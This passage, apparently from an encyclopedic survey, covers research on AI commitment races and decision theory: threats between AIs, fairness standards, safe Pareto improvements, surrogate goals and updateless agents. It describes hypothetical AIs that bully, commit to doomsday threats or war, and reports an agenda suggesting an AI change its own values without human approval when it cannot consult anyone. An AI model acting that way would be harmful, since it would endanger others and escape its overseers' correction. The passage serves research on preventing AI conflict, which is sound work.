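Kokotajlo brought these ideas together in *The Commitment Races problem*, published on LessWrong in August 2019. He used "consequentialist" for an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions, regardless of how its options came about. Such an agent is a bully because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and a coward because it gives in to credible threats, even malicious ones.

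Concern for reputation often restrains such agents. A consequentialist child will not hand over lunch money to a bully if that would invite more bullying later. Kokotajlo argued that this restraint can fail if the stakes are high enough or if reputation matters little. An agent that commits first can then control much of what a later one does. He added that "first" refers to what the agents have learned about each other, not to clock time. At any point in its reasoning, a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has discovered so far.

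He considered logical updatelessness an especially important case because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. The agent adopts the policy that looks best by its beliefs at that moment, and this policy includes a response to every threat and offer it might face, even from rivals it has not met and may not yet understand. If it was wrong about them, it will not revise the policy in response to later evidence.

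The agent's beliefs when it stops updating also determine whom it will bully. Kokotajlo explained in reply to a reader that if the agent believes others will simulate it and give in, its best policy is to make demands of them. If it believes someone has already committed to a threat against it, its best policy is to give in. Consequentialists therefore have a reason to become updateless before they learn of other agents' commitments.

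Another reader thought the agent need not do this in advance. Once it faced a threat, it could work out what it would have committed to if it had considered such a case earlier with its present intelligence. Kokotajlo replied that it is hard to say what the agent would have known in that imagined past, because its present intelligence includes what it has learned about threats. If the agent keeps too much of that knowledge, it will conclude that it should give in, but if it leaves out too much, it will follow commitments that now look foolish.

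The pressure to commit early is stronger in acausal bargaining, where agents that may never communicate reach agreements by predicting each other. Kokotajlo pointed out that an agent cannot bluff there, because others base their decisions on its actual reasoning. An agent that thinks longer before committing may therefore end up worse off, even if nobody has yet made a demand.

### Two standards of fairness

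Agents can also end up in conflict when they are only trying to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. Each regards a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but they use different standards of fairness. When they meet many years later, they become locked in all-out war.

One AI uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Kokotajlo gave no figures, but a simple example shows how these standards can conflict.

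Suppose agent X receives x and agent Y receives y. They can agree on any amounts, zero or more, that satisfy

y ≤ 10 and y ≤ 20 − 2x.

If they fight, both get 0. The Nash solution maximises the product xy, so y should be as large as possible for each x. Up to x = 5, the largest y is 10, so the product is 10x and rises to 50. Beyond x = 5, the largest y is 20 − 2x, so the product is x(20 − 2x), which falls as x increases. The Nash solution is therefore 5 for X and 10 for Y.

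The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 10 for both agents, so they receive equal amounts. Setting x equal to 20 − 2x gives x = 20/3, or about 6.67 for each agent.

If X follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and Y follows Nash, X demands 6.67 and Y demands 10. They cannot both get this, because giving X 6.67 leaves at most 6.67 for Y, and giving Y 10 leaves at most 5 for X. Each is demanding too much by the other's standard. If both have committed to fight in that case, they get nothing, although either standard would have given each of them at least 5.

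The agents conflict because each has adopted the standard that favours it. If X followed Nash and Y followed Kalai–Smorodinsky, X would ask for 5 and Y for 6.67, and they could meet both demands with some surplus left over. But an agent that commits before it knows whom it will face cannot check which standard the other will use.

### Objections and replies

One of the three objections Kokotajlo answered in his post was that advanced AIs would not make such obviously foolish commitments. He replied that an AI has a reason to learn more before it binds itself, but also a reason to influence others who may be learning about it. The second reason can lead it to commit before it has the wisdom it would have gained by waiting.

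He compared this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass, which makes the total prize grow, or to take the larger share and end the game. They do well if both keep passing, but each wants to stop just before the other does. Similarly, agents benefit as a group if they all learn more before committing, but each one gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

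Kokotajlo also doubted that threats and costly fights would be rare among AIs just because they are fairly rare among people. He thought that AIs could bind themselves more easily, by changing their own code. They could adopt a policy of punishing a single offence forever, which people can seldom do on purpose, and their commitments would be more credible. Some AIs might be hard to retaliate against, and reputation might restrain them less if they did not expect to live among powerful agents who would exploit weakness. He also pointed out that people do carry out brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where there is no government, and he wanted AIs to do so less often than people.

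The remaining objection was that if an AI could be persuaded to commit before anyone else did, it would also fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it was too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but did not want to rely on it. He suggested looking for other arguments of the same kind that might mislead an AI.

One reader also pointed out that a commitment is useless if the other side does not learn of it. In Chicken, a driver wearing a blindfold cannot see the other throw out the steering wheel, so the other gains nothing by doing it. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because the driver has decided to act on prior beliefs and hopes that the other will see this and adapt. The other driver can still look, but both might put on blindfolds, each wrongly expecting the other to keep watching,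 and crash.

Another reader expected agents to hesitate before binding themselves, because they would then be unable to respond freely to things they could not yet predict. On this view, agents compete mainly in knowledge, and the better informed will usually win. Kokotajlo agreed that agents must weigh the risks of committing too early and too late, but thought the race would push each of them to commit earlier than would be best for all. He did not accept that more knowledge always means more power. Suppose an ignorant agent commits to war unless it gets its way. A better-informed agent that foresees this and fears war will give in, while an agent that doesn't know about the commitment can't respond to it.

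Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but vaguely stated and weakly held. He was not certain that commitment races were a big problem, and he did not think disastrous commitments were the default outcome. He thought the stakes justified much more work, especially if acausal trade was real. He also thought that solving bargaining might be more important than giving AIs the right values. In a September 2020 note, he added that he now considered the problem one of the most important things to think about.

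Kokotajlo also recalled that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He was now glad that he had not been able to bind himself. A reader asked what would have gone wrong if he had. Kokotajlo said he had no clear example, only a nervous feeling about it.

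## Proposals for avoiding commitment races, 2019 to 2026

Committing first benefits an agent only if others give in once they learn of the commitment. Yudkowsky objected to Kokotajlo's account on these grounds, arguing that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. He illustrated a better response with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

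### Accepting unfair offers only sometimes

Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky's responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer can then expect slightly less than

5/6 × $6 = $5,

so the demand earns no more than a fair offer would have. For any demand of d dollars above 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/d. A demand for $9 succeeds about 56% of the time and again earns just under $5.

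A responder who accepted every offer would give proposers a reason to demand $9. One who refused every unequal split would remove that reason but get nothing from a proposer who demanded $6, perhaps because the two honestly disagreed about what is fair. Yudkowsky's responder still gets about $3.33 on average from that proposer. Committing earlier doesn't help the proposer, because the probability of acceptance depends only on the size of the demand.

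Once the proposer has irrevocably demanded $6, following the rule loses the responder money, because accepting for certain would bring $4 rather than an expected $3.33. As in the counterfactual mugging, the agent accepts a loss now because of what its policy achieves elsewhere. Here the policy discourages unfair demands, but only from proposers who foresee it.

Yudkowsky's rule also reduces the losses when agents have different standards of fairness. In the earlier example of two AIs dividing a resource, agent X considered 6.67 each fair (the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution), while agent Y considered 5 for X and 10 for Y fair (the Nash solution). If both had committed to fight, they got nothing. Now suppose one makes an offer and the other responds using the rule. If Y proposes its own standard, X thinks Y deserves only 6.67 of the 10 it is asking for, so X accepts about two thirds of the time.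 On average, X gets 3.33 and Y gets 6.67. If X proposes its own standard, Y accepts about three quarters of the time, and each gets 5 on average. Both outcomes are much better than fighting, but negotiations still fail a quarter to a third of the time, even though neither agent is trying to exploit the other.

Agents can then race to adopt a favourable standard of fairness instead. A responder who sincerely believed that the proposer deserved only $3 of the $10 would accept a demand of d dollars with probability just under 3/d. A proposer who knew this could do no better than ask for $3, leaving $7 for the responder. An agent therefore gains by settling on a greedy idea of fairness before others settle on theirs, provided the others find out and adapt.

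Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases well. He had said that commitment races happen between consequentialists in his narrow sense, and an agent that sometimes turns down $4 because of how the offer came about is not one of them. But he doubted whether the AIs that people actually build would handle these cases well. Experts asked to define rationality today would offer CDT, EDT or the game theorist's advice to choose the most profitable response to the other player's action. An AI might learn to think this way from its designers or its surroundings, or because this thinking works well enough in most situations. By the time it could change, it might already be in a race.

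Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a decision theory, even one stated as informally as UDT 1.1. He thought the answer might be for everyone to try to win the races as cleverly as they could, perhaps with some trading. Yudkowsky conceded a structural problem he could not resolve. He had been describing a property a solution should have, and did not know how to derive it from first principles.

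Kokotajlo later considered building resistance to bullying into an agent. The agent would maximise expected utility as usual, but it would also have a classifier that judges whether a course of action amounts to being exploited, and it would avoid any action the classifier flagged strongly enough. One commenter doubted that this would work reliably, because exploiters might not adapt to the agent's firmness and could follow the same reasoning to adopt equally firm rules against compromise. Kokotajlo answered that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, since exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. He agreed that such an agent might still suffer when others carry out threats they had committed to.

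How often that happens depends on what agents expect of each other. If most agents give in, agents gain by committing to bullying. If many have defences, bullying wastes resources and starts fights, and others may unite against the bully. Kokotajlo suspected that such asymmetries favour fair agents but did not think they were strong enough to solve the problem. Dai pointed out that people often give in to threats, and that AIs which learn from people may do so too.

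### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Agents that can read each other's source code can make their commitments conditional. An AI might commit to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player has made the same commitment. Two such AIs cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a program that always defects, because the other would then defect too.

When agents divide a resource, many divisions are possible and each agent prefers a different one, whereas both players in a prisoner's dilemma can easily see which outcome to aim for. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either can check.

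Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but the other could then exploit it by demanding more. Each therefore has a reason not to make the promise, and the AIs race instead to be the agent that others must accommodate.

A LessWrong contributor suggested a way for programs to deal with opponents that refuse to coordinate. Each program first attempts a "logical handshake", in which both work out which joint plan is best overall and carry out their parts. If this fails, the program limits what the opponent can gain. In the earlier game of Chicken, both drivers get 3 if both swerve, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4. Suppose Alice's program aims for both to swerve, but Bob's always goes straight. If Alice goes straight with probability s, Bob expects 4(1 − s), which is less than the 3 he would get by coordinating if s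 is above one quarter. With s just above one quarter, Alice expects slightly less than 0.75, compared with 1 if she always swerved.

This is Yudkowsky's rule applied to Chicken, and it depends on the same conditions. The handshake succeeds only if the programs have compatible ideas of what is best overall. A critic added that to attempt it, an agent must think about what the other will do, which an agent in a commitment race may want to avoid. The handshake can still work if both agents start out confident enough that the other will do its part, or if both consider it safe to find out.

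Agents could also commit to a procedure instead of a demand. In one version, they promise to use a fixed protocol to agree on a common model of the world when they meet, and then to apply a bargaining solution to it. This lets them leave the details until they know more. However, an agent that has promised to use the Nash solution may meet one that has promised to use Kalai–Smorodinsky, and both can still race to commit on whatever the procedure does not cover.

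### Commitments that can be withdrawn

Under the boomerang protocol, a commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period, during which the agent can withdraw it. The protocol needs a shared system for registering commitments, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, that can establish when each agent published its commitment.

Each agent must decide before the period ends whether to withdraw its commitment, but it keeps the decision secret until afterwards by publishing a hash, a kind of fingerprint that others cannot read but can later check against the decision. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so an agent has no reason to reveal it. An agent may make its decision depend on another commitment only if that commitment becomes final before its own.

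In the designer's example, Alice and Bob are playing Chicken with a waiting period of one minute. Each loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight alone gains 10, and a driver who swerves loses 20. Alice commits to going straight one second into the game. Bob has not noticed and makes the same commitment a second later. In an ordinary game they would now crash, but here Bob can see that he committed second, so he submits a sealed decision to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice decides to keep hers, so Bob swerves and loses 20 instead of 100.

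An additional rule lets them improve on this result. Bob offers to have both cars stop, to declare publicly that Alice is the braver driver, and to pay her 1. Alice would get 11 and Bob would lose only 1. She will withdraw her first commitment only if she can rely on Bob's new one, but his becomes final later than hers, so the extra rule allows Bob to let her decision depend on his. She may refuse in the hope of a better offer, so they could haggle until time runs out.

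The protocol aims to prevent a crash and to confine the race to the beginning, where the first to commit still gets the better outcome. Bob could go straight anyway, to frighten Alice or to build a reputation for ruthlessness that helps him in later games. Making everyone anonymous would remove the incentive to build such a reputation, but also the benefits of a good one.

The designer thought the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the system, since agents can avoid its rules by making binding commitments elsewhere. An agent might also announce its decision and pay a trusted proxy to submit it, which would make the commitment credible too early. If commitment races follow logical time, the register is also limited because it can record that Alice published first, but not that Bob had already predicted what she would do. Nor can it help agents that bargain without communicating.

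### Safe Pareto improvements

Other proposals accept that agents may make incompatible demands and try to reduce the damage. One is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, however that bargaining would have gone. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who appoint delegates without knowing how they will bargain.

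In an example of their construction, countries X and Y each send a delegate, who can demand territory or concede it. If both demand, their armies fight. The countries could instead equip their delegates with token forces, whose clashes do little damage. Neither delegate would choose a token force alone, because a real army would defeat it.

| X's delegate and Y's delegate | Payoffs with real armies (X, Y) | Payoffs with token forces (X, Y) |
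|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 2, 2 |
| X demands, Y concedes | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| X concedes, Y demands | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Both concede | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Both countries tell their delegates to use token forces but to bargain as though a clash still gave each side −5. The delegates then face a game with the same structure as before, and the construction assumes they play it the same way. If they would have fought a real war, each country now gets 2 instead of −5, and all other results are unchanged. If the chance of a fight is one quarter, each country gains 1.75 on average, and neither has to know that probability in advance.

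The delegates need the instruction to treat the clash as harmful. If they used its true value of 2, each would do better by demanding, whatever the other did, so they would always clash and the countries would miss the better outcomes in the table.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) state the assumptions that results on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) usually need, which are that players never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games of identical structure in the same way. They look for SPIs based on promises that others can check by watching the game, since a secret instruction to a delegate may be hard to verify. One such promise is disarmament, in which a player gives up certain actions. Players can also agree to settle a dispute by the result of a substitute game, as two armies might send out champions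 for single combat.

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. An agent gives its successor a new goal, such as keeping an otherwise worthless object intact. Failing at this goal does not harm the original agent. If the successor is as likely to concede to a threat against the object as to an equally credible threat against what the agent really values, a threatener may as well threaten the object, especially if that threat is slightly easier to carry out. Threats that are carried out then do less harm, while the successor concedes as often as before.

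Oesterheld later pointed out a gap in the justification for SPIs. Proving that token forces are better than the default does not prove that they are better than every other strategy the countries could have chosen. Even if they are, each country must still want to take part.

### When agents have reason to take part

In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied this question for agents that choose programs that can read each other. A renegotiation program makes the same demand it would have made without renegotiation. If the demands conflict and the other agent also uses a renegotiation program, both programs propose less damaging outcomes and adopt one that both proposed.

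In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still disagree. But both have also proposed to compete for control without doomsday devices, so they do that instead.

An agent might refuse to renegotiate for three reasons. A counterpart that also renegotiates might demand more because conflict has become less harmful. A counterpart that does not renegotiate might bargain more aggressively against agents that do. Both agents might also renegotiate but insist on different outcomes, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

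In the paper's solution, each agent offers a set of fallback outcomes, none of which gives the other agent more than it would get by conceding completely. The solution also ensures that no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. For the agents with different standards of fairness, X would get 5 by accepting Y's demand, and Y would get 6.67 by accepting X's. Both amounts are possible at once, so the agents could fall back to 5 and 6.67 instead of a war in which both get nothing, without having to agree on what is fair.

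The proof assumes that agents choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first. This is a serious restriction for a theory meant to help with commitment races. DiGiovanni wrote that unpublished work suggested the main argument does not need the assumption, but he had not yet checked this precisely.

Agents must also be able to verify how another program would have responded to different opponents. Otherwise they can't tell whether it is demanding more because they agreed to renegotiate. And they must not expect agents that reject renegotiation to treat them more harshly for accepting it. The argument against expecting this is that an agent A that renegotiates can withhold its fallback from any opponent B that bargains harder against such agents, so B would lose the protection that made harder bargaining attractive. But B might respond only to the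 fact that A renegotiates, without examining A's conditions.

DiGiovanni distinguished two ways an agent might show that it has not raised its demands. Under participation independence, it makes the same demand it would have made if its counterpart had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would refuse. It satisfies the first condition but not the second. Participation independence is enough for the 2024 result. Whether agents should also require foreknowledge independence remains open.

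### The agenda of April 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. The agenda focuses mainly on the risk that early AIs, or the people overseeing them, could make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) impossible later. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests letting an AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it cannot consult anyone.

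A surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that later threats will target something it doesn't value, has a reason to demand too much. Agents that want this safeguard may therefore face some of the same pressure to act early that makes commitment races dangerous.

The agenda also proposes testing whether current models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs, or make clear mistakes when reasoning about them. DiGiovanni reported, from experience rather than a formal test, that the models were mostly poor at such reasoning even when given substantial background material. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) set out a workflow for the tests. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk announced a brief report on the first of these tests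 and a benchmark still under construction, but said a shortage of researchers was holding back progress. According to the Center's *Research* listing, a later 2026 post developed the theory by examining why an agent might expect to do better by opting out of an SPI. It named three obstacles (the incentive to make higher demands, signalling aggressiveness, and the problem of selecting an SPI) and discussed when each can be blocked.

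One reader asked why sufficiently powerful AIs would not work all this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agreed that they probably would, but he was not certain enough to ignore the risk that their earlier decisions would stop them. Another reader argued that capable agents could settle on a fair split by following a policy like Yudkowsky's, under which threats gain nothing. The reply was that a threatener may have committed itself while expecting its victim to follow some other policy. It would then be bound to carry out the threat, even though making it was a mistake in hindsight.

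### Whether agents need to hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would have time to think before committing. On this view, an agent needs to commit before it reads others' commitments and before its own reasoning grows too large for others to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, because the agent can put off simulating others until it has decided what to commit to. The paper also argued that very simple agents that commit immediately are not a counterexample, because they either have no power or were built by cleverer agents with whom one can bargain instead.

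Two careful agents might still choose slightly incompatible commitments, so the post described a way to limit the damage. Each agent claims 51% of a pie and leaves the other 49%. If they both receive 50%, each first destroys the 1% by which the other exceeds its allowance. Each then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. If z is the final share of each,

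z = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − z),

so z = 47. Together they lose 6% of the pie. The further penalty prevents an agent from demanding 70% in the hope of meeting someone who will settle for 30%. Without it, the agent would still keep 49% when the gamble failed, which is as much as it would have got from a modest demand.

This works much less well for larger disagreements. If each agent claimed 60% and left 40%, the same rule would leave each with only 20%. The post assumed that superintelligent agents could predict each other's standards well enough to avoid this, but it also required them not to look at each other's commitments, so they would have to base their predictions on general knowledge of how such agents tend to think.

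Within days, the post's author raised doubts about the solution. On 13 April 2025, the author noted that an agent choosing a commitment might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to become vulnerable to a threat, and put the chance that the solution works at 75%. On 16 April, the author described a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent adopts a policy of giving in to anyone who became immovable before learning of that policy. The policy helps the agent when it meets such an opponent, and seems to give nobody a reason to become immovable, because it excludes anyone it influenced. But if many agents reason this way, the agents who do best are those who commit without knowing the others' policies, which brings back the commitment race.

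A commenter had proposed a different reason to expect fair outcomes. When an agent refuses to give in to an immovable opponent, it punishes the earlier decision to create that opponent. If unfair agents often make themselves immovable, others will become suspicious of all immovable agents and refuse more often, so unfair agents will gain less from the trick. This works only if an agent's refusal can influence decision-makers who may be too simple to simulate that agent. The author came to think this was possible, because even a complex agent may decide by simple methods that others can anticipate, but remained unsure whether commitment races end fairly.

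Kokotajlo had also suggested managing what an agent thinks about. An agent with a logical inductor could keep improving its beliefs but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it had found a good way to bargain. That would reduce the conflict between committing too early and learning too much. The proposal has the same difficulty that the post's author identified on 13 April, because general reasoning about bargaining may reveal how a particular rival will behave.

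Little experimental work bears on whether AI systems influence each other in this way. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studied acausal interactions, in which agents influence one another without communicating. One reader thought it showed that language models have some tendency to reason superrationally, choosing as though similar reasoners will make the same choice, but cautioned that cooperation between different models would also require other, possibly quite advanced, capabilities. A model may be wrong to expect that others will reciprocate.

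### What each proposal assumes

| Proposal | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Accepting unfair offers only sometimes | Proposers foresee the policy before they fix their demands, and standards of fairness are not too far apart |
| Conditional commitments | Agents can verify each other's commitments in time and can recognise a joint plan acceptable to both |
| Boomerang protocol | Everyone uses one trusted register, and binding commitments outside it are difficult or costly |
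| SPIs through delegates | Both sides take part, and delegates play games of identical structure in the same way |
| Renegotiation | Agents choose independently, can verify how others would have behaved, and do not expect harsher treatment for taking part |
| Committing without hurry | Agents can choose a commitment before they learn, even accidentally, what their rivals will do |

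## When an agent does better by not being updateless, 2009 to 2023

In September 2023, Dai published a list of seven open problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. Three of them were the instability of indexical values, commitment races and how to make an agent logically updateless. He also asked where an agent's preferences about its own place among many observers come from, since UDT turns disputes about how to reason about that place into differences of preference. He asked how humans, who cannot read their own source code, should reason about the links between their decisions and other people's. He wanted a better account of what would follow from a choice an agent does not make, and he noted that games are generally more confusing for updateless agents than for CDT agents. As far as he knew, nobody had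 definitively solved any of these problems, and he was not sure that UDT was on the right track.

The remaining item is a game in which a CDT agent does better than the updateless agents around it and would do worse if it became updateless. This is a problem for the main argument for UDT, which is that any agent able to rewrite itself would make itself updateless.

### Two TDT agents and one CDT agent

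Dai calls the game 2TDT-1CDT because its players are two agents that follow timeless decision theory (TDT) and one CDT agent. UDT agents would play the same way as the TDT agents. The game has the same rules and payoffs (6, 5, 1 and 0) as the prisoner's dilemma from Dai's 2009 exchange with Yudkowsky, except that nobody designs the third agent.

As before, the TDT agents cooperate, because they expect 2.5 from cooperating and only 1 from defecting, and the CDT agent gets 6. If the CDT agent converted to TDT, it would cooperate too and get 5. Converting would raise the others' expected payoff from 2.5 to 5, but the CDT agent has no reason to care about that.

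Dai had drawn a stronger conclusion from the 2009 version, in which a player submits an agent to face two agents built by Omega. If the player is a TDT agent and plays the game itself, it should rewrite itself into something that defects. Omega's agents cannot modify themselves, so the player's decision to rewrite itself does not imply that they will too. TDT would then not be reflectively consistent.

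Yudkowsky answered that anything that would make a TDT agent want to become a CDT agent should make it defect without rewriting itself. Dai replied that Omega's agents read the player's code before they choose, and could punish a TDT agent that defects. By rewriting itself first, the player becomes indistinguishable from one that had always followed CDT. Another participant doubted that this would work, because Omega's agents could infer that an apparent CDT agent had probably rewritten itself in this way.

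Yudkowsky also argued that the game lies outside the class of problems for which he had claimed TDT was reflectively consistent. In those problems, the agent's payoff depends only on what it decides. Omega's agents respond to how the player's decision depends on theirs, so two players who make the same move can get different payoffs. This protects the original claim by narrowing it, but leaves open what an agent should do when others respond to its way of deciding.

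Yudkowsky had suggested that Omega's agents defect against any CDT agent. A reader pointed out that this would deter only a designer who responds to incentives. In the reader's example, a random mutation makes Bob, a child born into a population of TDT agents, use CDT. He looks like everyone else, and he does better in anonymous prisoner's dilemmas than a TDT child would. No threat could have prevented the mutation, and the reader asked what would keep the number of Bobs small.

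### Is the CDT agent only exploiting a mistake?

One reader of the 2023 list thought the game posed no serious problem for UDT. The reader argued that it is always useful when others think their choices are linked to yours and you know they are not, just as it is useful to know that you can get away with cheating. Dai answered that nobody is being tricked. Everyone knows there is a CDT agent among the three, and the TDT agents correctly assign a 50% chance to facing it. They cooperate with accurate beliefs, and the CDT agent still does better than they do.

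Another participant attributed the advantage to being different from the rest, whatever decision theory one uses. A UDT agent with slightly different source code might also defect while the others cooperate. Dai replied that people hope small differences in code will not break the link between UDT agents' decisions. If they do, the claim that UDT agents cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has little practical meaning, since few agents would have exactly the same code. But if the link survives such differences, a UDT agent cannot easily defect while the others cooperate, as the CDT agent does.

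A further proposal tried to reproduce the effect with UDT agents alone. Suppose 99% of them wake in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms, and they meet at random without seeing each other's colour. The agents in red rooms might reason that they can defect, since so few of their opponents are in the same position. If only they defect, each of them expects

0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1 = 5.95,

while an agent in a blue room expects 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. But an agent that chooses its policy before it learns the colour of its room has a 99% chance of blue, so the policy is worth

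0.99 × 4.95 + 0.01 × 5.95 = 4.96,

slightly less than the 5 that everyone gets by cooperating. The proposal's author noticed this difficulty. The agents in red rooms would defect only if their colour were already part of their prior, and if they learned it later they should probably set it aside and cooperate. The CDT agent faces no such restriction, because it updates on everything it knows.

One commenter asked how a CDT agent could be sure that it was one. If it were unsure, it would have to avoid any thought that might reveal it was a UDT agent, whereas UDT agents would be free to examine their own minds. Another commenter answered that an agent follows CDT by judging acts by their effects, which requires no belief about which theory it follows. That seems right for the game as stated, although an agent deciding whether to convert does have to think about how it makes decisions.

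### Small groups and large ones

In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky had wondered whether members of a small group could get away with defecting if their decisions were linked to each other but not to those of a larger group. He doubted that agents could exploit this deliberately, because if every small group reasoned this way, their shared reasoning would make them one large group.

A reader in 2023 used group size to defend UDT. Suppose two groups enter a tournament of prisoner's dilemmas, and each picks the strategy that maximises its own members' average score. The larger group cooperates because its members often meet each other. The smaller group defects and ends up with the higher average. On this view, the larger group's members do worse because they care about more of the players, and they have no reason to rewrite themselves, since a member who switched to selfishness would harm the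 group it cares about.

Dai objected that the game lacks the symmetry this explanation requires. With two CDT agents and one TDT agent, the TDT agent is in the smaller group but gains nothing. It is certain to face a CDT agent, so it defects, and everyone gets 1. The game would be symmetrical only if the members of both groups coordinated and cared about their own group. Dai thought this misdescribed TDT agents, which cooperate because their choices are linked. A TDT agent would take over another one if it could do so safely.

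The reader then tried to derive such concern from the decision theory itself. In this derivation, a newly started TDT agent has not yet looked at the world or at its own utility function, which is in a sealed envelope. It could then commit to cooperating with every agent that ever wakes in the same situation. If this raises total utility, it also raises each agent's expected utility before it opens its envelope. The derivation requires an agent to choose before it knows what it values, a much earlier standpoint than most versions of UDT use. It also gives a CDT agent no reason to join once it has opened its envelope.

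Updateless agents have a firmer guarantee when they all want the same thing. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* points out that if all players in a game have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is an equilibrium that gives each player the highest possible expected utility. A player can then adopt UDT without assuming that the others have. This result applies to Dai's numbered copies, who each get $10 if they choose differently, but not to the prisoner's dilemma, where the players prefer different outcomes. In 2026, a commenter returning to Dai's game after seventeen years similarly wrote that formal versions of UDT were meant to solve problems of pure coordination, which don't include the prisoner's dilemma.

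### Which agents would survive

The story of Bob suggests that selection might favour CDT even if nobody chooses to adopt it. Suppose a share p of a large population is updateless, the agents meet at random, and everyone knows p. An updateless agent expects 5p from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if p is above one fifth. A CDT agent then expects

6p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 5p,

which is exactly 1 more than an updateless agent gets, whatever p is. If higher payoffs produce more offspring, the updateless share shrinks until it reaches one fifth. Beyond that point everyone defects and gets 1, although a wholly updateless population would have had 5 each.

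The same point came up in the discussion of Dai's list, where CDT looked more stable under evolution because a UDT minority gains no advantage among a CDT majority. One response was that an updateless agent can defect just as well as a CDT agent if it cares about its evolutionary success relative to others. If it cares more about its immediate payoff, it may reasonably accept a worse evolutionary position. This is a fair defence of the updateless agent's choice, but the CDT agent's payoff is also higher in absolute terms. It gets 6 instead of 5 in the original game, so it would refuse to convert even if it didn't care about outcompeting anyone.

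### Agents that lower their demands

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of learning agents, thought the problems on Dai's list were less open than he suggested. Her reply relied on infra-Bayesianism, which she had developed with Alex Appel. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for when the true environment may not be among the possibilities the agent can consider, or when the environment can simulate what the agent will do later and reward or punish it now, as Newcomb's predictor does.

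An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may instead allow a set of probability distributions without assigning a probability to each one. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result across the set. For example, a hypothesis might specify that an opponent will cooperate after certain moves and leave the rest of the opponent's behaviour open. This helps when agents have to learn about each other. If Bob is as complex as Alice, she may be unable to represent him exactly, but she can still learn a regularity in what he does. According to *Infra-Bayesianism*, a short introduction on the Alignment Forum, the approach also leads naturally to an implementation of UDT.

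Kosoy called the behaviour she expected from such agents "haggling". Each agent starts with the hypothesis under which it would do best, and acts on it until experience contradicts it. It then moves to the most favourable one left, so its demands gradually fall.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with Dai's payoffs, both agents first try to get 6 by defecting against a cooperator. Both fail and lower their demands. If they do so at about the same rate, they reach 5 together and can settle on cooperation. If one lowers its demands somewhat faster, it may accept an arrangement in which it always cooperates and the other defects a third of the time. The faster agent then averages about 3.33 and the slower one about 5.33. If one lowers its demands much faster, it may settle for the 1 it can guarantee by defecting, and the other can then do no better than defect too.

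With more than two players, the players lower their demands until some coalition can guarantee its members' demands, whatever the others do. That coalition then fixes its strategy, and the remaining players keep lowering their demands.

In 2TDT-1CDT, a CDT agent could therefore convert without loss by becoming an infra-Bayesian agent that lowers its demands very slowly. If the other two agents lower theirs faster, and at the same pace as each other, they settle on cooperating while the converted agent still defects and gets the 6 it would have had under CDT.

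### A rock that drives straight

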